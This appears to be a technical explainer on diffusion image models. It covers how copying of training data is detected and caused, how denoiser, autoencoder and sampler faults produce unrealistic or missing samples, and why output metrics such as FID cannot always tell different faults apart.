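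Another check for copying is to train two models on separate halves of the data and start both from the same noise. If they make nearly the same image, it cannot be a copy from either half, unless the halves share duplicates. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, use an exact theory of simple linear models to show that this agreement doesn't prove the models have learned the main structure of the data. For example, when the data vary 1.5 times as much along one direction as along any other, the models cannot begin to find that direction until there are four times as many examples as dimensions. They start to agree earlier, when the two numbers are comparable. Two models that leave out the same modes can also agree perfectly.

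### Data, duplicates, network size or training time?

Even a perfect test for copying would not show why a model copies. Sampling with a denoiser that exactly minimises its training error can only produce training images, as Bertrand and colleagues explain. Something must therefore keep a good model from reaching that minimum.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks of three sizes on datasets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale portraits. With a network of 4 million parameters, FID reached its lowest level after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per training image, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 9 million for 30,000. Doubling the network's width, which roughly quadruples its parameters, halved both times.

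These rules show why the cause of copying is hard to pin down. The wider network, with 16 million parameters, should begin copying at about 300,000 steps when trained on 2,000 portraits, so a model trained for 400,000 steps copies. Stopping at 200,000 steps would prevent this. So would using the 4-million-parameter network or doubling the number of portraits, since either change moves the threshold to 600,000 steps. The swap test would give the same result for the original model whether its developer blamed the training length, the network size or the number of portraits.

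Researchers also disagree about what mainly prevents copying in practice. Bertrand and colleagues emphasise the network's limited capacity, because their models stopped copying when the network could no longer fit the exact solution. Marion and Wu reply that standard networks have enough capacity to memorise, and that large models avoid copying mainly because training stops first. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) likewise recommends early stopping for oversized networks. The 1,000-image model that began to copy when trained three times as long supports this view, at least for small datasets. Bonnaire and colleagues accept both explanations. In their account, a large enough dataset prevents copying no matter how long training lasts, while with a smaller dataset, copying depends on when training stops.

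The denoiser's error can give an earlier warning of copying than the model's outputs. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, the error on held-out images began to rise while the error on training images kept falling, some time before copies appeared. Measuring these errors requires access to the network, not just a set of samples.

A model may also copy images because they appear many times in its training data, even if the dataset is large. Stein and colleagues note that copying mostly occurs when the training set is small or contains duplicates, and CIFAR-10 has many. The model trained on 200 images copied 128 of them, which suggests that the dataset was too small for that network and training time. If a model trained on millions of images copies only a handful, duplicates are a more likely cause. A developer can count how often each copied image occurs in the training data, but would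 have to remove the duplicates and retrain to find out whether they caused the copying.

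## What can go wrong inside a diffusion model?

A diffusion model can copy its training data because of the dataset, the network or the length of training. Other symptoms have just as many possible causes, and faults can arise anywhere from data collection to the last sampling step.

### Data, autoencoder and denoiser

The denoiser learns only from noisy versions of its training images, so if few of those images show crossed 7s, the model may draw crossed 7s badly as well as rarely. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) reports this pattern in world models, which predict the next video frame from earlier frames and an action. Their failures were concentrated in situations that the training data covered sparsely.

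Many image models, including Stable Diffusion, also depend on an autoencoder, which compresses each image into a smaller array of numbers and can decode such arrays back into images. The diffusion model learns to generate these arrays. If the compression discards small lettering, the diffusion model cannot restore it, and the lettering will look smeared in every output.

A natural way to check an autoencoder is to compress real images, decode them, and compute the FID between the results and the originals. In *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) did this for 13 published autoencoders and trained diffusion models on ImageNet photographs with each one. The FID of the decoded real images had almost no linear correlation with the FID of the generated ones. Autoencoders with higher pixel accuracy tended to go with worse generated images,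 with a correlation of about 0.8.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to holes between the compressed images. An autoencoder can make decoding easier by placing different images far apart, but this leaves holes that correspond to no realistic picture. Diffusion models make new images partly by combining nearby training examples, so their samples can land in the holes. To measure this, they took the midpoint between each compressed image and its nearest neighbour, decoded the midpoints, and computed their FID. This "interpolated FID" correlated with the FID of the generated images at between 0.82 and 0.92. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove that holes cause the bad images, because the comparison covered only thirteen autoencoders, which differ in many ways.

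Even with good data and a good autoencoder, the denoiser can make errors, and their symptoms depend on the noise level. At high noise, its estimates determine the broad content of an image, such as which digit it will be, so errors can lead to missing kinds of image, wrong proportions or blends of two kinds. At low noise, its estimates determine the details, so errors show up as rough textures or malformed parts. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026) mapped which pixels contributed most to the denoiser's error while a model was generating a malformed hand. As the noise fell, the largest contributions moved from the overall structure to the malformed area and finally to scattered pixels.

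### The sampling run

A sampler starts from pure noise, but the noisiest images in training still contain a trace of a real picture. This mismatch is harmless if the noise is strong enough. In a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values between −1 and 1, noise at a level of 80 typically shifts the average value by 80/√3,072, or 1.44, which hides the picture's overall brightness. At a level of 8 the shift is only 0.14, so a photograph that is 0.4 brighter than usual still stands out, and the denoiser learns to infer brightness from its input. If the sampler starts from pure noise at this level, the input nearly always indicates medium brightness, and the model will make too few very bright or very dark pictures.

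Taking too few steps also distorts the outputs. If the simplest sampler goes from the starting noise level to zero in one step, it returns the denoiser's first estimate, a blur close to the dataset mean. A few steps give a better result, but each step still relies on an estimate that becomes less accurate as the image changes.

Where a sampler places its steps matters as much as how many it takes. Lu explains that a step of a given size is much more aggressive at low noise, so steps should shrink as the noise does. For example, lowering the noise level from 80 to 0.08 cuts the variance a millionfold. A sampler that halves the variance at each step needs 20 steps, while one that takes equal steps in variance, each no larger than the final variance, needs about a million.

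A sampling run can also drift into states that were rare in the denoiser's training. In training, the denoiser's inputs are real images with noise added, whereas in sampling they are the results of earlier steps. One bad estimate can move the run into such a state and make the next estimate worse.

Guidance can cause failures even when the rest of the model works. Suppose the denoiser estimates a pixel as 0.2 without the user's prompt and 0.5 with it. At a guidance strength of 7.5, the sampler uses 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.45, which is far outside the valid range, so colours become saturated. Jin and colleagues found that guidance also causes the loss of weaker modes.

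### How the errors add up

Theorists usually split sampling error into three terms. In Lu's version, for a sampler that adds a little fresh noise at each step, the split is

*E* ≤ *A* + *B* + *c* Σ *h*ₖ *e*ₖ² / *t*ₖ⁴.

*E* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and generated distributions, the same quantity as the recall cross-entropy of Fox and colleagues. *A* is the error from the starting noise, *B* is the error from taking finite steps, and the sum is the error from the denoiser. At step *k*, *t*ₖ is the noise level, *h*ₖ is how much the noise variance falls, and *e*ₖ² is the denoiser's average squared error on real images with that much noise added. The constant *c* does not depend on the model.

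The terms add because Lu compares whole sampling runs with ideal ones. The probability of a run is the probability of its starting point multiplied by the probability of each step, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The formula gives an upper limit because the final image is only one part of a run, so the finished images may differ by less than the runs do, but not by more.

The starting term is at most the average squared length of a real image divided by twice the starting variance. For the small colour images, whose values have a standard deviation of 0.5 around zero, this bound is 768/(2 × 80²), or 0.06, at a starting noise level of 80. It rises to 6 at a starting noise level of 8.

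In the denoiser term, the effect of an error depends on both its size and the noise level. If the variance falls by the same proportion at every step, each step contributes in proportion to *e*ₖ²/*t*ₖ². An error of a given size therefore contributes 100 times as much when the noise level is ten times lower.

Lu treats the noise that remains when the sampler stops slightly above zero as a separate error. *From Score Matching to Diffusion* (Hurault, Terris and colleagues, 2025) lists it as one of four sources of error, along with the step size, the limited number of training examples and the imperfect optimisation of the denoiser. The paper studies Gaussian data and a linear denoiser, a case simple enough to calculate the errors closely instead of only bounding them. Even in this case the sources interact, because one part of the training error depends on the learning rate divided by the number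 of examples. The effect of a small dataset therefore depends on the learning rate used in training.

### Samples between modes

Some unrealistic samples fall between two kinds of real example. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, call this mode interpolation. Their simplest dataset consists of single numbers in clusters around 1, 2 and 3, each with a spread of 0.05. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 of these numbers and drew 100 million samples. Some landed in the gaps between clusters, where there was no training data. Such samples were rarer with more training data, more sampling steps or greater distance between clusters.

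The cause, according to Aithal and colleagues, is that a neural network smooths over a sharp jump in the ideal denoiser's estimate. Suppose a noisy number came from either the cluster at 1 or the cluster at 2. At a noise level of 1, a value of 1.48 has a 49.5 per cent chance of coming from the upper cluster, and 1.52 has a 50.5 per cent chance. At a noise level of 0.05, those chances are 2 and 98 per cent. A perfect denoiser's estimate must therefore rise almost vertically around 1.5 at that low noise level. The trained network learns a gentler slope, so it gives in-between estimates for a wider range of inputs, and some runs end between the clusters. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network with the exact denoiser, they saw no samples between the clusters.

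Aithal and colleagues then trained a model on simple pictures. Each picture could contain a triangle, a square and a pentagon, each in its own column and never more than once. About 5 per cent of the generated pictures contained the same shape twice. Averaging the pixels of two real pictures wouldn't give this result, so they argue that the interpolation happens in the network's internal features. Their evidence is a two-dimensional map of those features, in which pictures with two squares lie between two groups of normal pictures. This evidence is weaker than that from the single numbers, where the exact denoiser is available for comparison. They offer the same explanation for the hands with too many or too few fingers generated by a model they trained on 5,000 photographs of hands.

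#### Run variance

Runs that end between modes tend to keep changing course. Aithal and colleagues record the denoiser's estimate of the clean image at each step in a chosen part of the run, and compute the variance of these estimates:

run variance = average of (estimate − mean estimate)².

The run variance is 0 if the last four estimates are all 1.0, and 0.05 if they are 1.2, 1.8, 1.4 and 1.6. For images, the calculation also averages over pixels. A filter then discards the samples with the highest variance.

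Sobieski and colleagues later tested the filter on more datasets. They report the probability that a randomly chosen faulty sample has a higher run variance than a randomly chosen good one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Data | Aithal and colleagues: faulty samples removed | Good samples kept | Sobieski and colleagues: chance of ranking correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single numbers | 95% | 98% | – |
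| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% | – |
| Simple shapes | 95% | 95% | 0.58 |
| Hands | 80% | 81% | High |
| Handwritten digits | – | – | 0.60 |
| Animal faces | – | – | 0.55 |
| Human faces | – | – | 0.53 |

The two results for shapes are hard to reconcile. A filter that removes 95 per cent of the faulty samples and keeps 95 per cent of the good ones must rank at least 90 per cent of pairs correctly, but the other result was 58 per cent. The studies used different networks and slightly different definitions of a faulty sample, so the filter's performance may depend on such details. Sobieski and colleagues chose the best part of the run for each dataset, so a poor choice there doesn't explain the low values. Unclear labels might explain some of them, since two other detection methods they tested did only a little better, at 0.57 to 0.67.

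Even at the accuracy originally reported for shapes, if 50 of 1,000 pictures were faulty, the filter would flag about 48 of them and about 48 of the 950 good ones, so half of the flagged pictures would be fine. This is acceptable for cleaning a dataset but not for diagnosing a single image. Run variance has also been adapted to time series. For example, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation with Diffusion in Multi-Variate Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) measures the spread separately for the given and the generated parts.

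FID is a poor guide to these faults. Sobieski and colleagues devised a correction that, in the low-noise part of a run, steers the model away from states where the output can vary in too many independent directions. The correction cut the share of malformed hands from 29.3 to 9.0 per cent, but FID got slightly worse, from 16.3 to 16.6. Two metrics of variety also fell because extra fingers had counted as variety, but they were almost unchanged among well-formed hands. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise found that FID does not consistently track the number of images with wrong counts of objects or fingers.

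#### Is the denoiser to blame?

Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (*Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, 2026) dispute that smoothing is the whole cause. They compare DDIM, a sampler whose only randomness is the starting noise, with DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every step. Their analysis assumes an exact denoiser and well-separated clusters. Late in a run, the sample moves quickly to the line between the two nearest clusters and then along it. Samples drift away from the midpoint of this line, but only slowly when they are very close to it, so a DDIM run that arrives there late may not have time to leave. In DDPM, the fresh noise moves the sample off the midpoint.

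The paper's experiments with a trained network on 25 clusters are consistent with this. DDIM produced far more samples between clusters than DDPM, and the gap remained when DDIM used more steps. Adding a few DDPM steps near the end of a DDIM run reduced the number of these samples.

The theory explains how a run can get stuck, but not how often this happens. With an exact denoiser and vanishingly small steps, the two samplers produce the same distribution, as Ashiq and colleagues acknowledge, so neither could leave many samples in the gaps. Taking more steps did not remove the difference between the samplers, so errors in the trained denoiser probably account for much of it, and fresh noise helps to correct them. This explanation would also fit Aithal and colleagues' test with the exact denoiser.

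Samples between modes are not always failures, because users sometimes want combinations of attributes that the training data lack, as *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out. A new combination of hairstyle and hat is acceptable, for example, but a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is a mistake. *RODS* (2025) notes that the field has no agreed definition or standard benchmark for such failures, which makes detection rates from different studies hard to compare.

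### Rare runs that blow up

The denoiser term in the error formula uses the average error on noisy real images. *Score Accuracy Along the Forward Diffusion Does Not Certify Numerical Stability* (Zhou, 2026) proves that this average can be as small as we like while the sampler remains unstable.

The theorem concerns data within a bounded range. For any tolerance, there is a smooth denoiser whose average error is below that tolerance at every noise level. If the sampler could take infinitely small steps with this denoiser, its runs would be well behaved and almost indistinguishable from ideal ones. With a finite number of steps, almost all runs still end close to where they should. As the number of steps grows, the share of runs that end elsewhere shrinks, but the average size of the output grows without limit.

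Zhou constructs this denoiser by changing a perfect one only in a remote region that noisy training images almost never reach, so the change adds almost nothing to the average error. There, the flawed denoiser pulls the sample back towards the data with a force that grows faster than the distance. Infinitely small steps are safe, but a finite step can overshoot.

Suppose a step changes *x* to *x* − 0.01*x*³, leaving out the rest of the update. A sample starting at 5 moves to 3.75 and continues inwards. A sample starting at 15 jumps to −18.75, then to 47, about −1,000 and about 10 million. The threshold between the two behaviours is just above 14. Smaller steps move this threshold outwards, so fewer runs cross it, but the runs that cross have more steps in which to grow. They grow enough to outweigh their rarity, so the average diverges.

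This is consistent with the error formula because, as Lu points out, two distributions can have a small Kullback–Leibler divergence and still be far apart on average if a tiny share of the probability moves a very long way. An output metric would probably miss the problem too. If one run in a million blows up, a set of 50,000 images has only about a 5 per cent chance of containing one.

Zhou extends the result to any number of dimensions and to samplers that add no fresh noise. Two denoisers can have exactly the same average error while only one is stable. The problem can also arise in DiT-S/2, a standard small image network, with suitable parameter values. The proof only shows that such values exist, and gives no reason to think ordinary training would find them.

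Zhou's experiments also don't estimate how often an ordinary run would reach the remote region. Zhou deliberately trained four small networks to have the flaw, using 8-by-8 images whose correct denoiser always returns zero. The networks were accurate in ordinary runs, with typical errors of 0.012 to 0.024. When Zhou started runs in the remote region, the typical pixel value grew by a factor of 7.9 to 14.7 over eight steps.

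#### Limiting the denoiser's output

To fix this, Zhou projects the denoiser's output onto a region known to contain the data. A perfect denoiser returns an average of real images, so its estimates must lie between −1 and 1 if every real pixel value does. An estimate outside this range is therefore wrong, and moving it to the nearest point inside reduces the error. For pixels, this means clipping each value to the range, which some image samplers already do.

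After clipping, each step moves the sample to a point between its current position and an estimate inside the range, plus any fresh noise, so the sample can no longer overshoot. Zhou proves that the average size of the outputs then stays bounded no matter how many steps the sampler takes. In the experiment, typical pixel values fell from 35–46 to 2.6–3.7 instead of growing.

The method needs a known range and does not correct unrealistic images within it. In the example with clusters at 1, 2 and 3, clipping would leave a sample at 1.5 unchanged because it lies well inside the range of the data.

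### Faults and their symptoms

The table lists the symptoms each fault can produce on its own. The faults include overfitting to the training images, which causes copying. A dash means the mechanism gives no particular reason to expect the symptom. A real model may have several faults at once. If a model never makes night scenes, for example, a developer could suspect the data, the denoiser, the starting noise, the number of steps or the guidance.

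| Fault | Unrealistic samples | Missing kinds | Too little variety within a kind | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps or duplicates in the training data | Malformed examples of rare kinds | Kinds absent from the data | Rare variants absent | Small or repetitive datasets |
| Poor autoencoder | Smeared detail, failed blends | – | Fine differences lost | – |
| Denoiser error at high noise | Blends of two kinds | Weak modes lost | Similar layouts | – |
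| Denoiser error at low noise | Rough texture, extra fingers | – | Similar textures | – |
| Denoiser fits its training images too closely | – | Kinds it never copies | Only the stored variants | Yes |
| Starting noise unlike training | – | Very dark or bright scenes | Similar brightness | – |
| Too few or badly placed steps | Blur, leftover noise | Outputs near the average | Outputs near the average | – |
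| Drift into unfamiliar states | Distorted or extreme images | – | – | – |
| Too much guidance | Saturated colours | Weak modes suppressed | Outputs too alike | – |

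## Why can different faults give the same outputs?

A metric that uses only samples can't distinguish two faults that lead to the same output distribution. Two models with these faults are equally likely to produce any given set of samples, so the metric takes the same values with the same probabilities for both, whatever its formula, encoder or number of samples. A better metric could measure more exactly how many night scenes a model is missing, but neither it nor a person who looks at every image could tell which of the two faults is the cause.

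If two faults would produce exactly the same output distribution, by Bayes' rule, looking at the outputs should not change the odds between them. For example, a developer who thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that the fault is in the sampler rather than the denoiser should still think so after looking at 50,000 images, or a million.

In principle, any faulty model's outputs could also come from a model whose only problem is its training data. Someone could generate a huge number of samples from the faulty model and train a second model on them. If the second model learned this data perfectly and its sampler took small enough steps, its outputs would have the same distribution as the first model's, even though its denoiser and sampler had no fault.

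### Two models that make the same mistake

The slants of handwritten 1s show how different faults can give the same outputs. In real writing, the slants again have mean 0 and variance 1. The sampler starts at noise level 1, where real slants with noise added have a variance of 2, so it draws its starting values from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2. With very small steps, the simplest sampler follows the differential equation d*x*/d*t* = (*x* − *D*)/*t*, where *t* is the noise level and *D* is the denoiser's estimate.

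If the real slants have variance *v*, the best denoiser is *D* = *v x*/(*v* + *t*²), which shrinks a noisy slant towards the mean. Here the correct *v* is 1.

Model A has the correct denoiser but takes only one step from noise level 1 to 0, so it returns the denoiser's first estimate, *x*/2. Halving every value divides the variance by four, so the outputs have variance 0.5.

Model B takes so many steps that its step error is negligible, but its denoiser behaves as if *v* were 1/3. With this denoiser, the differential equation is d*x*/d*t* = *t x*/(*v* + *t*²), and *x*/√(*v* + *t*²) stays constant along any solution. Going from noise level 1 to 0 therefore multiplies *x* by √(*v*/(*v* + 1)), which is ½ when *v* is 1/3. The outputs again have variance 0.5.

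Both models draw 1s that are too alike, and both have a Fréchet distance of (1 − √0.5)², or 0.086, from real handwriting. A given starting value also produces the same slant in both models, so knowing the starting values would not help anyone tell them apart. Doubling the number of steps raises A's variance from 0.5 to 0.72, and quadrupling it raises the variance to 0.85. B's variance stays at 0.5 in both cases because the fault is in its denoiser, which needs improving.

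Many other models give a variance of 0.5. A two-step model does so if its denoiser is correct for data with a variance of about 0.64. So does a model with the correct denoiser and very many steps that starts from pure noise with variance 1 instead of 2. B's fault could come from a network that learned badly from good data, or from one that learned perfectly from slants with a variance of 1/3, perhaps because whoever collected them chose only neat writers.

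In real models, step error and denoiser error can be similar in size. In *SynBoost*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured both on a diffusion model of ImageNet photographs. They divided the sampling run into nine intervals and started each one from real images with the right amount of noise for that point in the run. The sampler crossed each interval once in 111 small steps and once in a single large step. They measured the denoiser's error as the difference between the small-step result and the correct noisy image, and the step error as the difference between the two results. The denoiser's error was larger at most noise levels. Yu and colleagues needed images from inside the run and two sampler settings to separate the errors, and a set of finished images provides neither.

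### Faults that cancel

Two faults can also cancel each other out. Model C takes one step, like A, but its denoiser assumes a variance of 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The single step multiplies *x* by *v*/(*v* + 1), which is 1/√2, so the output variance is exactly 1. The outputs are therefore perfect by any metric, even though the denoiser is wrong and the sampler takes far too few steps.

| Model | Variance its denoiser assumes | Steps as built | Output variance | With twice the steps | With four times the steps | With unlimited steps |
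|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.33 | Very many | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 2.41 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.41 |

Repairing either of C's faults alone makes its outputs worse. With unlimited steps but the same wrong denoiser, its Fréchet distance rises from 0 to 0.036. With the correct denoiser but still only one step, C becomes A and the distance rises to 0.086. A developer who tried one change at a time and kept only those that lowered the distance would reject both repairs.

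C's numbers are contrived, but errors also partly cancel when nobody has chosen them to. *Diffusion models for Gaussian distributions* (Pierret and Galerne, 2024) used Gaussian data with the same covariance as CIFAR-10 photographs, which made it possible to derive the exact denoiser and calculate each error. The paper measured error as the Wasserstein distance between pixel distributions, which for Gaussians is the square root of the Fréchet distance. Samplers often stop just before the noise reaches zero. With unlimited steps, this early stop alone caused an error of 0.18. Heun's method, a sampler that evaluates the denoiser twice per step to correct its direction, had a total error of only 0.13 with 250 steps. The error rose to 0.16 with 500 steps and 0.17 with 1,000, because there was less step error to offset the error from stopping early.

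Faults can also make each other worse, which makes it harder to tell which one caused the error. Pierret and Galerne trained a standard network on images of a Gaussian texture and compared Heun's method with a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step. With the exact denoiser, Heun's method had the better FID, 0.04 against 0.09. With the trained network, its FID was 19.4 and the other sampler's was 1.02. Changing the sampler removes most of the error, and replacing the network with the exact denoiser removes nearly all of it, so either Heun's method or the network could seem to be the cause.

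Some researchers cancel errors on purpose. In *Finite-Step Geometry of Marginal-Preserving Velocity Fields in Generative Flows*, Obzherin and Khrulkov (2026) consider a round cloud of points in a plane that should grow to 2.01 times its radius. One step of the simplest sampler moves each point in a straight line and reaches only 1.7 times the radius. They add a rotation to correct this. Rotating a round cloud doesn't change its distribution, so the rotation would have no effect on the result if the steps were very small. But in one large step, it pushes each point sideways by 1.08 times its distance from the centre. By Pythagoras, the radius then grows by the required factor of √(1.7² + 1.08²) ≈ 2.01.

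This kind of repair works only for the sampler it was designed for. In a test on handwritten digits compressed to 16 numbers each, Obzherin and Khrulkov tuned a correction for the simplest sampler, run with four steps. The correction cut the error in the spread of each digit class from 0.461 to 0.024. With two steps of Heun's method, the same correction gave an error of 0.773, compared with 0.134 without it.

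### Errors that leave no trace in the outputs

The rotation is one of many such errors. Horvat and Pfister (2024), in *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models*, treat the denoiser's estimate as a push on each sample and prove that any such push is the sum of two parts. One is a gradient, which points uphill on some landscape, and the other moves samples around without changing how many are in any place. With small enough steps, the outputs are exactly right if and only if the gradient part is right. Training penalises errors in both parts, so a denoiser can have a substantial training error and still produce correct outputs.

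A network's behaviour also depends on training choices that the output distribution doesn't reveal. In flow matching, training pairs noise samples with real images. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) explains that changing the pairing can make the network learn a different motion, even when the distributions of noise and images stay the same.

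For samplers that add fresh noise at every step, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects*, calculate exactly how much of a change is visible in the outputs. They compare an altered sampler with the original and define the path cost as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions of whole sampling runs. Their result is

*C* = *V* + *H*,

where *C* is the path cost, *V* is the divergence between the two output distributions, and *H* is the average divergence between runs that end in the same output. The proof writes the probability of a run as the probability of its output multiplied by the probability of the rest of the run given that output, then takes logarithms, as in Lu's error formula. Since *H* can't be negative, the path cost limits how much the outputs can change, but it doesn't determine how much they do change.

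Suppose a sampler starts at 0 and has two steps, each of which adds fresh noise with variance 1. Someone then alters it so that each step also shifts the sample by +1. Each shift adds its square divided by twice the noise variance to the KL divergence between the original and altered paths, so the total is ½ + ½, or 1 nat (the unit of information for natural logarithms). The output mean moves from 0 to 2 while the variance stays at 2, so *V*, the part of the divergence visible in the outputs, is 2²/(2 × 2), also 1 nat. If the second shift is −1 instead, the path divergence is still 1 nat, but the shifts cancel, so *V* is 0 and *H*, the hidden part, is 1 nat. Each complete run would then give an average of 1 nat of evidence that the sampler had been altered, but no number of outputs would reveal the change.

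Guo and colleagues give a more realistic version, using 24 steps of a diffusion model for two-dimensional Gaussian data. Their two alterations each shift only the first coordinate and have a path cost of 2 nats.

| Alteration | Path cost | Visible in the outputs | Hidden in the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts that reinforce each other | 2 | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| Shifts that cancel | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The reinforcing shifts move the mean of the first coordinate by almost two standard deviations. The cancelling shifts leave the output distribution unchanged, and would still do so if they were ten times as large. Guo and colleagues also altered trained image models, and found that changes with equal path cost had different effects depending on when in the run they occurred.

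An output metric can lose further information. Guo and colleagues show that, for small changes, the average of a feature captures a share of the path cost visible in the outputs. This share is the squared correlation between the feature and the relative change in each output's probability. If a change makes strongly left-leaning and strongly right-leaning 1s equally more common, this correlation is 0 for slant, so the average slant does not reveal the change at all.

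#### How much of a trained denoiser's error is visible?

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, ask what share of a denoiser's error is still detectable at the end of a run. In each run, they multiply the denoiser's error at every step by that step's fresh noise and add up the products. Their observability coefficient is the share of this total's variance that one can predict from the final image. It is 0 if the image contains no information about the total and 1 if the image determines it.

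On CIFAR-10 the coefficient was between about 0.25 and 0.35. This is only a rough figure for ordinary models, because the errors in the experiment were differences between successive models, each trained partly on images from the one before, and the researchers made the prediction from a classifier's features of the final image.

Khelifa and colleagues consider complete invisibility "highly non-generic", meaning that a trained network's errors would cancel exactly only by an unlikely coincidence. Errors that depend on the image usually leave a trace, while errors that are the same for every image at a given noise level are harder to detect. This makes it less likely that large faults often go completely undetected. But a trace doesn't help much to identify the fault, because many different errors can leave the same one.

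The trace is also only a rough guide to the size of the error. For small errors, Khelifa and colleagues prove that the divergence between the output and training distributions is between about *η*/8 times and 4 times the denoiser's total squared error along the run, where *η* is the observability coefficient. When *η* is 0.3, the upper limit is about a hundred times the lower one.

Conversely, errors of the same average size inside a model can affect its outputs differently. *Beyond Trajectory Matching* (2026) proves this for networks trained to imitate another network's sampling runs. In its example, two imitators have the same average error, but one shifts the mean of the outputs and the other widens their spread.

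### What can narrow the causes

Developers usually know more about a model than its outputs. The developer of model A knows that it takes one step. If they also knew that the denoiser had the form *v x*/(*v* + *t*²), they could solve 2(*v*/(*v* + 1))² = 0.5, find that *v* is 1, and conclude that the denoiser is right and the single step is the problem. This inference depends on a formula that links each fault to its effect on the outputs, and nobody has such a formula for a network with millions of parameters.

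Experience with similar models can partly replace the formula. If nine out of ten earlier models with the same design and symptom improved with more steps, a developer can reasonably start with odds of 9 to 1 that the next one will too. The outputs can't raise those odds if another fault would produce the same distribution, but they can rule out faults that would produce a different one.

Gaussian data provide an example of how one might rule out possible faults. Pierret and Galerne calculated how much each direction in the data contributes to the error. The error from the starting noise generally grows with the variance of the direction. When Heun's method continues to zero noise, it instead goes wrong in the directions with the least variance. Two samplers can therefore have the same total error spread differently across directions.

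With Gaussian data, the effects of different faults can differ in only a few ways. Hurault and colleagues prove that a linear but inexact denoiser still produces Gaussian outputs, so every such fault appears only as a wrong mean or covariance. The effects can differ in more ways with real images, but developers don't know in advance what pattern each fault would leave.

#### Metrics for each class or prompt

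Computing a metric separately for each class or prompt can reveal some of these patterns. Suppose the digit model also draws 7s, whose slants have a variance of 0.1, and each class starts from the right noisy distribution. With the correct denoiser and one step, the model keeps 50 per cent of the variance of the 1s but only 9 per cent of the variance of the 7s. A second model takes very many steps, but its denoiser assumes a third of the correct variance in both classes. It also keeps 50 per cent for the 1s, but it keeps 35 per cent for the 7s. Measuring the 7s separately therefore distinguishes two models that match on the 1s.

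This conclusion depends on the denoiser using a variance that is wrong by the same factor in both classes. If it used a third of the correct variance for the 1s and a twelfth for the 7s, it would match the one-step model in both. More generally, if two models have the same output distribution for every prompt, no metric computed prompt by prompt can distinguish them.

*Geometry-Aware Discretization Error of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, with 50 sampling steps, the sampler setting that gave the best FID varied strongly between ImageNet classes. A problem concentrated in certain classes may therefore come from the sampler, and is not by itself evidence that the training data for those classes were poor.

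#### Comparing training runs

Developers can also compare models whose training differed in one known way. Li, Lin and Yu (2026) apply this to copying in *A Theoretical Analysis of Memory and Overfitting Phenomena in Stochastic Interpolation Models*. For a denoiser that closely fits its training set, they write each output as a training image plus deviations caused by the step size, the denoiser's error and any fresh noise. Any of these could explain a slight difference between an output and its nearest training image.

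They then trained the same type of network on 256, 1,024 and 4,096 ImageNet images and tracked copying during training. The models trained on small subsets produced images that closely matched their training examples. Comparing the runs links copying to dataset size, which the copying rate of a single model could not do. Besides adding data, using a smaller network or training for less time can also prevent copying.

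## What does changing the sampler's settings show?

Two models with identical outputs at one sampler setting may differ at another. Extra steps repaired the one-step model of handwritten 1s but did not improve the model with the wrong denoiser. The probes that need the least compute rely on such differences. An evaluator changes one setting, generates new images and recomputes the output metrics, without retraining the network.

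The table gives the response to expect from each fault if it is the only one.

| Fault | More steps | Weaker guidance | More fresh noise during sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps too large | Better, then level | Little change | Often worse |
| Guidance too strong | Little change | More variety | No clear prediction |
| Denoiser error early in the run | Little change | No clear prediction | Better |
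| Denoiser error late in the run | Little change | No clear prediction | Worse |
| Starting noise unlike training | Little change | Little change | Better |
| Gaps in the training data | Little change | Little change | Little change |

### Number of steps

With the simplest sampler, halving the step size cuts the error of each step to about a quarter, but the run needs twice as many steps, so the total error roughly halves. With Heun's method, the total error falls to about a quarter. Step error can therefore be recognised by how the metric approaches a plateau, with the remaining gap shrinking by a similar factor each time the number of steps doubles. A denoiser error affects the height of the plateau.

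Chen ran a small sweep of sampler settings on a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, comparing 200 generated images with 200 real ones at each setting.

| Steps | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 173.6 | 0.0789 |
| 15 | 138.3 | 0.0223 |
| 25 | 130.8 | 0.0148 |
| Real photographs instead of generated ones | 121.0 | 0.0004 |

Most of each FID value comes from small-sample bias, as the last row shows. KID doesn't have this bias, so it is the better guide here. It fell by about 70 per cent between 5 and 15 steps and by a third between 15 and 25, so large steps caused much of the error at 5 steps. Both metrics were still improving when the sweep ended, so it doesn't show where they level off. Even at 25 steps, Chen's own metric gave a larger difference between generated and real images than it did for any of 499 random relabellings. That remaining difference could come from the step size or the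 denoiser.

The number of steps at which FID levels off depends on the sampler as well as the network. Karras and colleagues took three trained networks and recorded how many denoiser evaluations each needed to come within 3 per cent of its best FID. Changing only the sampler reduced this number by factors of 3.2, 7.3 and 300. They also found that images improved when the low-noise steps were shorter than the spacing that made the error nearly equal at every step, which suggests that errors near the end of a run harm the images more.

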